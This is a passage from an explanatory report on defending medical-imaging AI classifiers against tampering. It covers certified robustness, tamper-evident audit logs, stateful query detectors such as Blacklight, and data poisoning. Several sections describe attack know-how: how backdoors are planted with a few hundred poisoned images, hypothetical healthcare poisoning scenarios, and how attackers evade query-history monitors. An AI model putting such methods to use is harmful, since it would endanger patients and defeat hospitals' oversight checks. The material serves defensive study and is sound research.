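If *σ* is 0.25 and the attacker moves the image by 0.25, the worst-case share for "healthy" is Φ(0.645), or 74%, so "healthy" still wins. The share falls to 50% when ‖*δ*‖ is 1.645 × 0.25, or 0.41, the radius the formula gives. Any real classifier does at least as well as this worst case. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

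The software has to estimate *p*_A by counting. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading answer and 100,000 more to calculate a cautious lower limit for its probability. If that limit was one half or less, the software gave no answer. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of stating a radius that was too large. That chance comes from the defender's random noise, so an attacker cannot increase it by choosing the image carefully.

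### The guarantee in grey levels

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 values. If these values run from 0 to 1, changing each one by *c* produces a change of length 388*c* in the whole image. A radius of 0.41 therefore covers a change of about 0.001 to every value, roughly a quarter of one grey level.

The noise that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2018 was 0.02 for every value, which gives it a length of 7.8, about 19 times the radius. With changes limited to one grey level, the slower attacks left Ma and colleagues' classifiers with almost no accuracy. A change of one grey level in every value has length 1.5, which still exceeds the radius.

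A stronger majority can increase the radius only to a limited extent. If the classifier gave the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the lower limit for *p*_A at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, and the radius would be about 0.95. With a million unanimous copies, the radius would be only about 1.09. Reaching a radius of 7.8 with 100,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the whole range from black to white, and the classifier would still have to give the same answer every time.

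Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Neighbouring pixels show much the same thing, so a classifier can in effect average them. Averaging over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels would reduce noise with a standard deviation of 2 to about 0.13. Large shapes such as the heart might remain visible, but a nodule smaller than a block would probably be lost.

The table shows how certified accuracy fell as Cohen and colleagues required larger radii on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the required radius. The second column converts each radius into an equal change to every value of a 224 × 224 image.

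| Radius | Equal change, in grey levels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 44% |

These scores are seven years old, and later methods have improved on them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that much of the difficulty arises because an ordinary classifier was not trained on such noisy images and performs badly on them. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. A newer approach uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove noise from each copy before the classifier processes it.

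Accuracy under attack is still low on general image benchmarks, even when no proof of robustness is required. On 100 of the ImageNet categories, *SORA* reports 57.26% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 18.56% under AutoAttack with changes of up to eight grey levels. Slower training methods may do better.

### Two minutes per image

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. At that speed, a hospital group with a million single X-rays a year would need three or four of the same graphics cards running all year, which is affordable. But certifying a 300-slice CT scan one slice at a time would take one card more than nine hours per patient.

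Fewer copies would often be enough. If 95.2% of them give the leading answer and the noise is 0.25, the radius is 0.41 with 100,000 copies and about 0.36 with 1,000, which take about a second to process. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the radius in a single step, with nearly the same certified accuracy as the slow method in its tests. A buyer would need to ask whether such an estimate still comes with a stated chance of error for each image, because without one the radius is not guaranteed.

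A vendor can also measure certified accuracy once, on test images, and use a vote over fewer copies of each image in daily work. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' software took 0.15 seconds per image and gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can trigger such a refusal with a change slightly shorter than *R* that brings the vote close to a tie. The hospital can then treat the scan like one that a detector has flagged.

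### Few certificates for diagnoses

Medical researchers have mostly applied these ideas to tasks other than diagnosis. A limited search found no medical study from 2025 or 2026 that reports certified diagnostic accuracy at a series of radii, as Cohen and colleagues did for photographs. Pramana and colleagues include randomised smoothing in their design, but in their main results they report only accuracy under attack. They say that certification takes a lot of computation for large models and that using it for realistic medical workloads is still an open problem.

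Methods that require less computation may help with that. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes PromptSmooth, which adjusts a medical model's text prompts so that it can handle noisy images. This takes far less computation than retraining the model.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presented the first robustness certificates for software that outlines organs or lesions. The researchers combined smoothing with a diffusion model and tested the method on five public datasets of chest X-ray, skin lesion and colonoscopy images. The certified outlines overlapped well with the correct ones even on very noisy images.

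Outlining is harder to certify than classification because the software gives a separate answer for every pixel. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 answers. If each guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 66 of them could be wrong, so certifying the whole outline requires much stricter guarantees for each pixel.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, analyse all the outputs together. They apply many random alterations to an image, record how far the outputs move, and calculate a region that should contain the output for nearly any further alteration drawn in the same way. They then sort the pixels into those whose label holds, those whose label changes and those for which the region is inconclusive. They tested the method on lung X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes.

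The phrase "drawn in the same way" matters for security because attackers don't choose alterations at random. If the region covers 99.9% of random alterations, an attacker can search for the remaining 0.1%, whereas a dusty lens or a noisy sensor produces something like a random draw. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that this kind of measure is more practical than worst-case robustness for judging whether to trust a medical model under realistic disturbances. That seems right for ordinary image faults, but not for fraud.

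In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) certify a model's confidence instead of its answer. A well-calibrated model should be right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. An attack can destroy that relationship without changing any diagnosis, which would matter in a hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor. The authors' upper limit on calibration error under attack is the sum of the model's calibration error on unaltered images, an allowance for the small sample, and *L* × *R*, where *L* is how steeply the confidence changes as the image changes and *R* is the maximum size of that change. They set *R* to 0.1 and tested four networks on 11 MedMNIST tasks.

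On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the earlier ones, the limit held for between 90% and 99% of the confidence groups. On the other three it held much less often, in some cases for only 23%. A mathematical guarantee shouldn't fail that often, but this one can because Fillioux and colleagues measure the steepness only at the image itself and assume that it is no greater nearby. The limits were also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the true error on a scale from 0 to 1. They call their work an exploratory first step, and the word "certified" overstates the result.

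### Following every possible change through the network

Bound propagation gives a guarantee with no random noise and no chance of error. Suppose an attacker can set one pixel between 0.50 and 0.54 and another between 0.30 and 0.34. A unit in the network that subtracts the second from the first must return a value between 0.16 and 0.24. Software calculates these limits layer by layer, up to the network's final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pneumothorax" is above the highest possible score for "no finding", no permitted change can alter the answer.

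The simple method's limits can grow wider than the true range of values because it ignores how the values depend on one another. For example, if a value's limits are 0.08 apart and a later unit subtracts the value from a copy of itself, the true result is always 0, but the simple method allows anything from −0.08 to 0.08. After many layers, the limits may be too wide to show whether an attack could change the model's prediction. More careful methods track these dependencies, which gives narrower limits but takes more time and memory.

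*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a current tool of the careful kind. The tool verified a small network on all 25 handwritten digits tested, for changes of up to eight grey levels. It verified none of 30 harder cases from a 2021 competition. It found a successful attack in ten, reached no verdict in 14 and hit the 15-minute time limit in six. It also can't yet handle transformers, a type of network increasingly common in medical imaging. For medical outlines, it uses the same random sampling as Hashemi and colleagues, a team with many of the same members.

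The tool can also check the effect of small changes to the model itself, such as rounding its parameters so that it runs on a phone. With errors in one layer about as large as 8-bit rounding would cause, it verified 69 of 100 digits. If a vendor certifies the full model but ships a compressed one, as the malaria researchers did, the certificate does not cover the shipped model.

Another family of methods limits how fast the network's output can change as the image changes, for any input. These methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, according to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), but they suit fewer types of network and often certify robustness only against smaller changes to the image.

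### Certificates against patches

An attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount, so a guarantee against small changes doesn't protect against patch attacks. But a patch covers only part of the image, and a defense can take advantage of that by using a different kind of vote.

Suppose the software cuts a 224 × 224 image into 224 overlapping vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and the last ones wrapping round to the left edge. The classifier labels each strip separately, and each label counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 strips (32 + 19 − 1), wherever the attacker puts it. If the vote was 170 to 54, a patch that changed all 50 votes would leave it at 120 to 104, and the answer would stand. To be sure of surviving any patch of this width, the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes.

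The drawback is that each vote is based on only a narrow strip of the patient's chest. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker uses a single patch no wider than 32 pixels. It would apply to a small sticker next to a mole, but not to a larger object that an ophthalmologist fixes to the lens.

### When noise is longer than disease

Early diabetic retinopathy may show up only as a few tiny red dots. Adding or removing a dot that is four pixels by four and darker than its surroundings by 0.2 in each colour is a change of length 1.4. Invisible noise of one grey level across the whole image has length 1.5. If a smoothed classifier had a radius of 1.5 around a photograph, that noise could not change its answer, but neither could adding or removing the dot.

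The measure of distance is wrong for this task, so more computing power can't solve the problem. A limit on the largest change to any single value would separate the two cases easily, since the dot changes some values by 0.2 and the noise changes none by more than 0.004. Bound propagation can certify such a limit but scales poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise works on large networks, but the limit it certifies is on the total length of the change.

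Many other attacks change an image by far more than any certified distance. CT-GAN completely changes a patch of tissue when it adds or removes a cancer, and a scan substituted from another patient differs from the original almost everywhere. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual guarantees are also unlikely to cover rotation, which is a questionable but easy trick for a dermatologist taking a photograph. If someone has poisoned the training data, a certificate may show only that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer when the image changes slightly.

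Cullen and colleagues object more generally that a certified answer may still be wrong. The radius is only a distance within which the answer stays the same, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A classifier that called every X-ray healthy would get a certificate on every image. An attacked image can get one too, if the attacker has moved it far enough into the wrong region. They conclude that today's guarantees may offer more "security theater" than security, especially if a hospital relies on a certificate and drops other precautions. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to work out where to search, so only trusted users should see them.

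A certificate proves that tampering below a certain size made no difference to the result, though it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the image. Suppose a hospital receives an image and calculates a certified radius of 0.41 around it. If somebody altered the image by less than 0.41, the original lies within that radius and would have received the same answer. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, which can still be invisible on a large image.

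### Ending one contest

Defenders of certification can accept most of this, because their case rests on the failure of the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues describe how researchers proposed defences that others then broke with stronger attacks, and most of the detectors in the previous section were broken too. A hospital that buys such a defence has to keep checking whether somebody has beaten it. A correct certificate removes that need for one class of changes. It holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters and fully understands the defence, and it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This advantage grows as AI makes it easier to search for new attacks, because no attack limited to the certified changes can succeed.

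A narrow guarantee can also be part of a wider defence. Signatures can deal with substituted scans and pasted tumours, provided that the attacker doesn't control the signing. A certificate could cover cases where a clinic adds slight noise to a photograph before anyone signs it. Cullen and colleagues think the absence of a certificate is the most reliable information. An insurer could therefore send every uncertified claim to a human reviewer, who would then see the borderline images whose classification is easiest to change.

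For large medical images, though, certification still covers only very small changes. The example radius of 0.41 is too small to allow a change of even one grey level in every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph, and a dishonest clinic has no reason to stay within it. The defenders are right that attacks within the certified radius no longer work, but the experiments suggest that attackers would make changes beyond it. Certification looks more promising for small images, where the same radius allows more change per pixel, nearly two grey levels for an image 32 pixels wide.

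When a vendor describes a model as "certified", a hospital or insurer should ask for the certified radius and convert it into grey levels at the image size the product uses. It should also ask how the vendor measured distance, what share of diagnoses were both correct and certified at that radius, and whether the certified model is the one in the product.

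## Audit logs and query histories

Signature checks, detectors and certificates apply before anyone acts on a classifier's output. If an attack gets past them, investigators depend on what the hospital recorded at the time. Suppose a patient's chest X-ray scored 0.04 for pneumothorax, and the patient waited six hours for a radiologist, who found a collapsed lung. An ordinary classifier mistake could have caused that delay, but so could someone altering the image, swapping the model, raising the threshold or editing the score.

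### What the record has to contain

| Item to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The image file, or its hash | Whether the classifier received the image that the PACS holds |
| Preprocessing software and settings | Whether resizing or cropping changed what the classifier received |
| Hash of the model's parameters | Whether the hospital was running the model it had approved |
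| Score and threshold | Whether the X-ray should have moved up the list |
| Time, account and machine | Which account or program sent the image, and from where |
| What the clinician saw and did | Whether the answer affected the patient or a payment |

The investigator would first compute the hash of the X-ray in the PACS and compare it with the logged one. If they differ, the classifier received a different file. If they match, the next step is to run the same model on the same image again. A second score of 0.04 confirms that the classifier really gave that answer, whereas a score of 0.93 suggests that someone tampered with the model or the log. (Differences in the last few decimal places are normal, because processors round in different ways.)

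A hash is enough for the comparison, but the rerun requires the image itself. Even if the record is complete and everything matches, the investigator can't tell whether the classifier made an ordinary error or somebody altered the image before it reached the PACS. To find out, the investigator would need the scanner's signature or copy of the image.

### What hospital logs record now

DICOM defines a format for audit messages, which machines can send to a log when someone logs in, opens a study (the images from one examination) or deletes one. Its fields cover who did something, what they did, when, from where and to which patient's records. None is specifically for an image hash, a model version or a score. An optional free-form field could hold all three, but each vendor would choose its own labels, so a hospital with five AI products might get five formats.

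The messages can also lack detail. When somebody views or changes images, the standard message in DICOM (2025) identifies the study, not the individual images. If an intruder altered ten slices of a 300-slice CT scan, the log might show that an account had updated the scan, but not which slices. Products also don't have to send a message for every event. DICOM leaves hospitals to choose which events trigger messages, partly to limit network traffic, so a missing message is weak evidence that nothing happened unless the hospital can show that the trigger was on.

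IHE, an organisation that writes rules for using health standards together, builds on these messages in a profile called Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA). Machines identify themselves to each other with certificates, users log in, and every machine sends its audit messages to a repository. IHE's *ITI Technical Framework* describes this as a surveillance log. The log should show what normal operation looks like, so that staff can notice anything unusual, and leave out other details, especially any that would reveal health information. IHE did not design it for detailed forensic analysis and expects each product to keep a separate log for that. A draft revision of ISO's standard for audit trails in health records similarly limits the audit log to events and assumes that the record system itself stores any changes to the data.

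A hospital that followed all these rules might therefore be able to prove that the AI software opened the patient's X-ray at 14:02, but not what the software received or returned. Those details may exist only in the vendor's log.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Whoever runs a log can usually edit it. IHE's *Record Audit Event* lists any access or change to the log itself, except the arrival of new messages, as an event to report. But an administrator who can delete one entry can probably also delete the report of that deletion. A tamper-evident log lets others discover such deletions, though it can't prevent them.

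In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the records, the software computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The newest hash depends on every record in the log. Changing one digit in record 500 changes *h*₅₀₀ and all the hashes after it.

A chain alone has the same weakness as a hash stored beside its file, because the administrator can change record 500 and then recompute the later hashes. For a million short records, this takes an ordinary computer a few seconds, and the new chain is consistent. Somebody outside the administrator's control must therefore hold a recent hash. If anyone later changes the records that the log contained at that moment, the recomputed chain will no longer match this 32-byte value, which reveals nothing about the patients.

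To check a single entry in a chain, the outsider needs all the later entries to compute the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four records A, B, C and D, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results for A and B together and does the same for C and D. It then hashes those two results together to get a single hash, called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the hospital provides C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. From these, the outsider can compute the root and compare it with the one they already hold.

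Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of four records needs two hashes, eight records need three, and 1,048,576 records need 20, or 640 bytes. An insurer can use the proof to check the entry for one disputed claim without seeing the entries for other patients. The hospital should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise the insurer could guess the contents of a neighbouring entry, such as a name, a time and a score, and test the guess against the hash.

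### A deleted scan

Suppose a PACS administrator makes an altered copy of a CT scan and deletes the original at 14:20. The PACS logs the deletion as entry 48,213. Under DICOM (2025), the entry must include the time and the person or process that deleted the study.

Every hour, the hospital sends the newest hash and the number of entries to a neighbouring hospital. At 15:00 it sends the hash 5d20 (an invented value) for 48,260 entries. That evening, the administrator removes entry 48,213, renumbers the later ones and recomputes the chain, so nobody can detect the removal from the log alone.

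In June, the patient's lawyer asks for an audit. The auditor computes the hash of the first 48,260 entries and gets e81b instead of 5d20, which proves that somebody has altered the log. The hash from 14:00 still matches, so the first altered entry was logged between 14:00 and 15:00. The hashes can't restore the missing entry, but the auditor knows which hour to look for in backups and in the logs of other machines.

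The administrator would have escaped this check by removing the entry before 15:00, because the neighbouring hospital would then have received a hash of the altered log. Sending hashes every minute would leave much less time to alter the log undetected. IHE's profile also includes forwarding software that can pass messages to other repositories as they arrive, but those messages, unlike the hashes, contain patient data.

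Someone could also escape detection by turning off the deletion message before deleting data. A hash chain can't reveal a missing entry if no machine ever created it. Having two machines log the same event helps, and DICOM allows this because either end of an exchange or a separate monitor can report the event. The outside party that holds the log's hashes should also have no reason to help the suspect. In a dispute between a clinic and an insurer, each could hold the hashes of the other's log.

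### Thousands of nearly identical images

A log of the images that users send to a classifier can also reveal an attack in progress. A black-box attacker may study the model by sending it slightly different versions of the same image, which typically takes thousands of queries or more. Detectors that examine one image at a time may miss the attack, but a system that compares each new image with earlier ones can detect the repetition.

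Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed such a system in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It uses a neural network to reduce each image to 256 numbers, which should stay similar if someone shifts, rotates or brightens the image slightly. For each new image, the system finds the 50 most similar images the same user sent before. It raises an alarm if their average distance from the new image is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm.

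The defence was tested on small everyday photographs against two standard attacks. Both attacks always succeeded, but one needed about 14,700 queries and set off 288 alarms on average, and the other needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. If the service closes an account after each alarm, an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example. Transforming each image to disguise the queries still set off at least 100 alarms. The defence therefore works mainly by making attacks harder to carry out.

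How much losing an account hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to get another. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker who switched accounts after each alarm got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Hospital accounts are harder to get than accounts on a public website, but the test by Mirsky and colleagues showed that an intruder on the network can steal many at once.

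Blacklight ignores accounts and compares each image with those from all users. It works as follows:

1. Round every pixel value to one of about six levels, after adding secret random values so that an attacker can't predict where the levels begin and end.
2. Cut the image into overlapping strings of 20 or 50 values and hash each string.
3. Keep 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any earlier image.

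A Blacklight fingerprint stays mostly the same when one pixel changes, unlike an ordinary file hash. Rounding removes many small changes, and the rest affect only the strings that contain them.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries. The slowest detections took 18 to 42 queries on average. When Blacklight rejected every image it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fingerprints for a million images take up about 2 GB. A large web service would have to clear them every day or two, which would help an attacker willing to wait, but a hospital could easily keep several years' worth.

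### Why normal scans cause trouble

Li and colleagues also designed attacks to exploit how Blacklight works, and these failed once Blacklight used its secret random values. But other researchers later evaded it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that keep their queries just different enough to avoid alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded Blacklight with a simple attack. A hospital's query history will therefore probably catch standard attack tools, but it may miss an attacker who has studied the defence.

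A defender can respond by raising an alarm at weaker similarities, but this causes more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved an upper limit on the detection rate. Let *M* be the average distance between two ordinary images, *β* the typical size of the attacker's random changes and *φ* the false-alarm rate. The limit rises with

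*M* / (*β*(1 − *φ*)).

The limit also depends on the number of pixels and on how consistently the system measures differences between images. The defender can raise the limit by accepting more false alarms, and the attacker can lower it by making larger changes. If ordinary images are half as far apart, changes half as large give the same limit.

This is a problem for radiology because its images are so similar. Hooda and colleagues experimented with everyday photographs, and chest X-rays probably differ much less from one another. A patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every morning for three weeks, in the same bed and with the same tubes. Neighbouring slices of a CT scan are often nearly identical too.

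After Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates, Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of photographs they had collected by searching for the same keyword, and 1.74% of video frames. In a hospital, software may send the same file again after a network fault, so the detector would have to let exact copies through. This should be safe, because an attacker learns almost nothing by sending the same image twice.

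Lee and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by also examining the classifier's scores. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a pattern over time. Their system looks for groups of at least 15 similar images and then applies a statistical test for such a pattern. On larger photographs, its false-positive rate averaged 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight, and it detected nearly all the attack queries. The improvement is impressive because more than a quarter of the innocent images in the test were camera stills with much the same background. But if the rate were the same in a hospital, a million scans would still produce 60,000 false alarms.

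Sick patients' scores can also follow a pattern. As a collapsed lung heals, the daily pneumothorax scores might fall steadily from 0.93 to 0.10, and the test could flag the recovery as an attack. A hospital could use its own records to tell the difference. Twenty-one daily X-rays should have 21 orders and 21 capture times, whereas a thousand nearly identical X-rays linked to one order would need an explanation.

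None of this helps against an attacker who doesn't need to query the hospital's classifier. Finlayson and colleagues calculated their black-box noise on a substitute model, so the target's query history would have contained only one altered copy of each image. A dishonest clinic might also buy the same classifier the insurer uses and practise on its own copy. If that copy runs on the clinic's computers, neither the vendor nor the insurer would see the queries.

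### Proving which model gave the answer

An entry in a tamper-evident log can be false from the start. If an insurer logs a score of 0.31 and names the approved model, the clinic may want proof that this model produced that score. The simplest check is to have an independent party rerun some cases. If the insurer falsified 100 of 10,000 scores, rerunning a random 5% of all cases would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one false score. But the checker needs the images and the model, and the vendor may refuse to share the model.

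A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a particular model produced a score, without sharing the model. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each image, the software turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed parameters give the stated score when applied to an input with a particular hash. Anyone can check the proof much faster than the software can produce it, and with a suitable method the check reveals neither the parameters nor the image.

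Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the classifier. Systems published in 2025 took from a few seconds for a classifier of small images to minutes for each word from a large language model. For a million X-rays, one machine would need 58 days at five seconds per image, or 19 years at ten minutes per image. An insurer could reduce the computation by proving only disputed scores, if it had kept the inputs. These systems usually also need the model converted to whole numbers, so the vendor has to check that the converted model is as accurate as the original.

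Such a proof would expose an insurer that adds noise to images of diseased retinas. It contains the hash of the image that the classifier received, which the clinic could compare with the hash that the camera stored at capture. The clinic and the insurer would have to agree beforehand on how to resize the image. The proof does not show whether the model is accurate or has a backdoor.

### Storage and privacy

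Storing the exact images a classifier received may take less space than hospitals expect. An uncompressed colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes up about 150 KB, so a million need 150 GB. A million full-size X-rays, each with five million pixels at two bytes per pixel, would need about 10 TB, but the PACS normally keeps those anyway. A hospital could save space by immediately comparing the hash of each X-ray the classifier receives with the hash of the PACS copy, and storing a second full-size copy only if they differ. It would then have to protect the PACS copy from deletion for as long as investigators might need it.

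Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the log contains. Retinal photographs can identify patients, and a log that links patients to scores also reveals their possible diagnoses. Chen and colleagues store encoded versions of images partly because keeping users' original queries longer than necessary puts privacy at risk. Encoded images may still reveal something about the originals. A file hash reveals much less, although someone who already has the image can use the hash to confirm that the hospital processed it.

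How long to keep records depends partly on how long an attack might go unnoticed. A missed cancer may come to light two years later, and an insurer may audit claims even later. A reasonable compromise is to keep the hashes for many years and the images for a shorter time, subject to any legal minimum. The hospital can keep patient details outside the chain and put only their hashes in it. It can then delete a patient's details, along with the random number it added before hashing, without breaking the chain.

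### From a changed file to a culprit

Hashes can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a file changed, but identifying who changed it takes other evidence. DICOM audit messages identify people by login name. If the account "jmiller" changed a scan, the person responsible may be Miller, someone who stole Miller's password, or someone who found Miller's workstation unlocked. AI software is listed under a program identifier, which may not show who started the program. If the system can't determine which participant initiated an event, the message marks no participant as the initiator.

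Investigators therefore have to combine the log with outside evidence, such as door records, staff rotas and remote connections. The clocks must agree. If the PACS clock is ten minutes slow, the log may place the change before Miller arrived at the workstation. ATNA requires machines to synchronise their clocks for this reason, but it lets each hospital choose its login method. A smart card ties an action to a person more closely than a password that several nurses share.

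An insurer may not need to identify which employee edited a photograph. If a clinic signs every claim and its contract makes it responsible for the images, a mismatch with the camera's hash can justify refusing payment. Prosecuting a doctor would require more evidence, and a hospital that suspects an employee should not treat a login name as proof of guilt.

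## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Suppose the investigation of that six-hour delay finds nothing wrong. The scanner's signature matches the X-ray, the classifier received the same file that the PACS holds, the model's hash is the one the hospital approved, and a rerun gives a score of 0.04 again. The investigators would get the same results if someone had corrupted the model before the hospital approved it, but the hospital would probably conclude that the classifier made an ordinary mistake.

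Defences that examine inputs miss this kind of attack because the input may be genuine. A backdoor's trigger could be a sticker that a radiographer puts next to the patient, or something that belongs in the picture, such as one brand of pacemaker, in which a detector of adversarial noise would find nothing to flag.

### Eight scenarios and a few hundred images

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Farhad Abtahi and three colleagues, examines how poisoning might happen in healthcare, based on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025. The table lists the paper's eight hypothetical scenarios.

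| Poisoned system | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier | Insider with access to the PACS | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises on treatment | Insider who rates its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology classifier that many hospitals train together | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
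| Software that writes up patient visits | Group of fake patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider with access to old triage records | Over a year | Low |
| Large pretrained model sold to 50–200 institutions | State, competitor or vendor's employee | Over a year | Medium |

The last column gives the researchers' confidence in each scenario. They reserve "high" for scenarios that healthcare studies directly support, and none of the eight qualifies. In the fake-patient scenario, between 200 and 500 people book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, and the hospital later trains its models on the resulting notes. Every record would be authentic, so checking signatures and logs would not reveal the attack. The researchers put the cost at $20,000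 to $200,000 and know of no precedent.

The only measurements in the analysis are the sample counts and success rates, which come from other researchers' laboratory experiments. In those experiments, 100 to 500 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier, which then classified 70% to 95% of the images containing the trigger as the attacker intended. Language models needed 100 to 500 poisoned examples for success rates of 60% to 80%. Most of the image experiments used everyday photographs.

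Abtahi and colleagues conclude that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. On this view, 250 images could corrupt a model that learns from a million. If training goes through the data three to five times, the model processes poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total, however many clean ones there are. Their conclusion is plausible for an artificial trigger, because clean images don't contain the trigger and so don't correct what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones.

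For image classifiers, though, the evidence they cite is weak. They attribute the figure of 100 to 500 to BadNets, an early and well-known backdoor attack. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) repeated BadNets with its original settings and poisoned 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images in the smaller of its two datasets and about 128,000 in the larger. A few hundred might also have worked, but this attack isn't evidence of that.

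The pneumonia scenario goes further beyond the evidence, because its trigger is the patient's demographic group. Suppose a million training X-rays include 5,000 of pneumonia patients from that group, and an insider relabels 250 of them as healthy. The model would still train on the other 4,750 with correct labels. Mislabeling 5% would do some harm, but it seems unlikely to make the model miss most pneumonia in the group.

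The researchers acknowledge that their detection times are expert judgement. The paper gives a range of 6 to 12 months in its summary but 6 to 24 months in its results. Nobody has measured how long it takes to discover a poisoned medical model in use, because there are no confirmed cases.

### Comparing models that have little in common

The researchers' main proposal for detecting poisoning is MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). A hospital would run the same image through several models from different vendors and with different architectures, as well as older versions of its own model. MEDLEY shows doctors where the models disagree instead of averaging their answers. An attacker who poisons one vendor's data would affect only some of the models.

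The hospital would first record how often the models normally disagree and then look for changes. If the vendors' current models agree with one another but not with the older versions, medical practice or equipment has probably changed. If one vendor's model starts to disagree with all the others, especially about one group of patients, somebody should examine that vendor's data.

Comparing models' outputs would probably reveal a model that misses pneumonia in a whole group of patients much more easily than a backdoor that is rarely triggered. According to Abtahi and colleagues, expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagree on 4% of a million X-rays a year, the hospital has 40,000 disagreements, and an attacker who triggers a backdoor ten times adds ten. But if a group of patients has 2,000 pneumonia cases a year and a model's miss rate for that group rises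 from 10% to 70%, the model makes 1,200 additional errors, all in the same group and in the same direction.

Comparing models could still help with a single suspicious case. If four other models detect a collapsed lung and the hospital's own model gives it a score of 0.04, an investigator has reason to examine the training data. But if several vendors started from the same corrupted pretrained model, as in the last scenario in the table, their models may all give the same wrong answer.

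MEDLEY is an untested proposal for this purpose. The researchers mark every configuration as unvalidated and have not measured the computing cost or the number of false alarms.

They also recommend models whose intermediate results people can check. Dynasmile, a program for orthodontists, reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. A poisoned version might place a landmark in an anatomically impossible position, which a simple rule would catch. But a more careful attacker could aim for measurements that are false but anatomically possible.

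### From one wrong answer to the poisoned examples

*Poison Forensics* describes a method for tracing a successful poisoning attack from one input the model got wrong back to the training examples responsible. This is hard because poisoned examples work as a group, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing. A standard method that measures each example's influence separately reached less than 69% precision and recall on a small image dataset. On a large one, it was still running after 15 days on four graphics cards.

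Shan and colleagues therefore look for groups:

1. For each training example, calculate how the parameters in the model's last layer would shift if the model forgot that example. Examples that taught the model similar things produce similar shifts.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these shifts.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster. The software trains the copy to rate every possible answer as equally likely for that cluster, while keeping its answers for all the other data.
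4. Run the copy on the input that went wrong. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the cluster is innocent and the software sets it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters turn out to be innocent.

Let *F* be the original model, *F*⁻ the copy, *x* the input and *y* the wrong answer. The test in the fourth step is whether

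*ℓ*(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ *ℓ*(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*),

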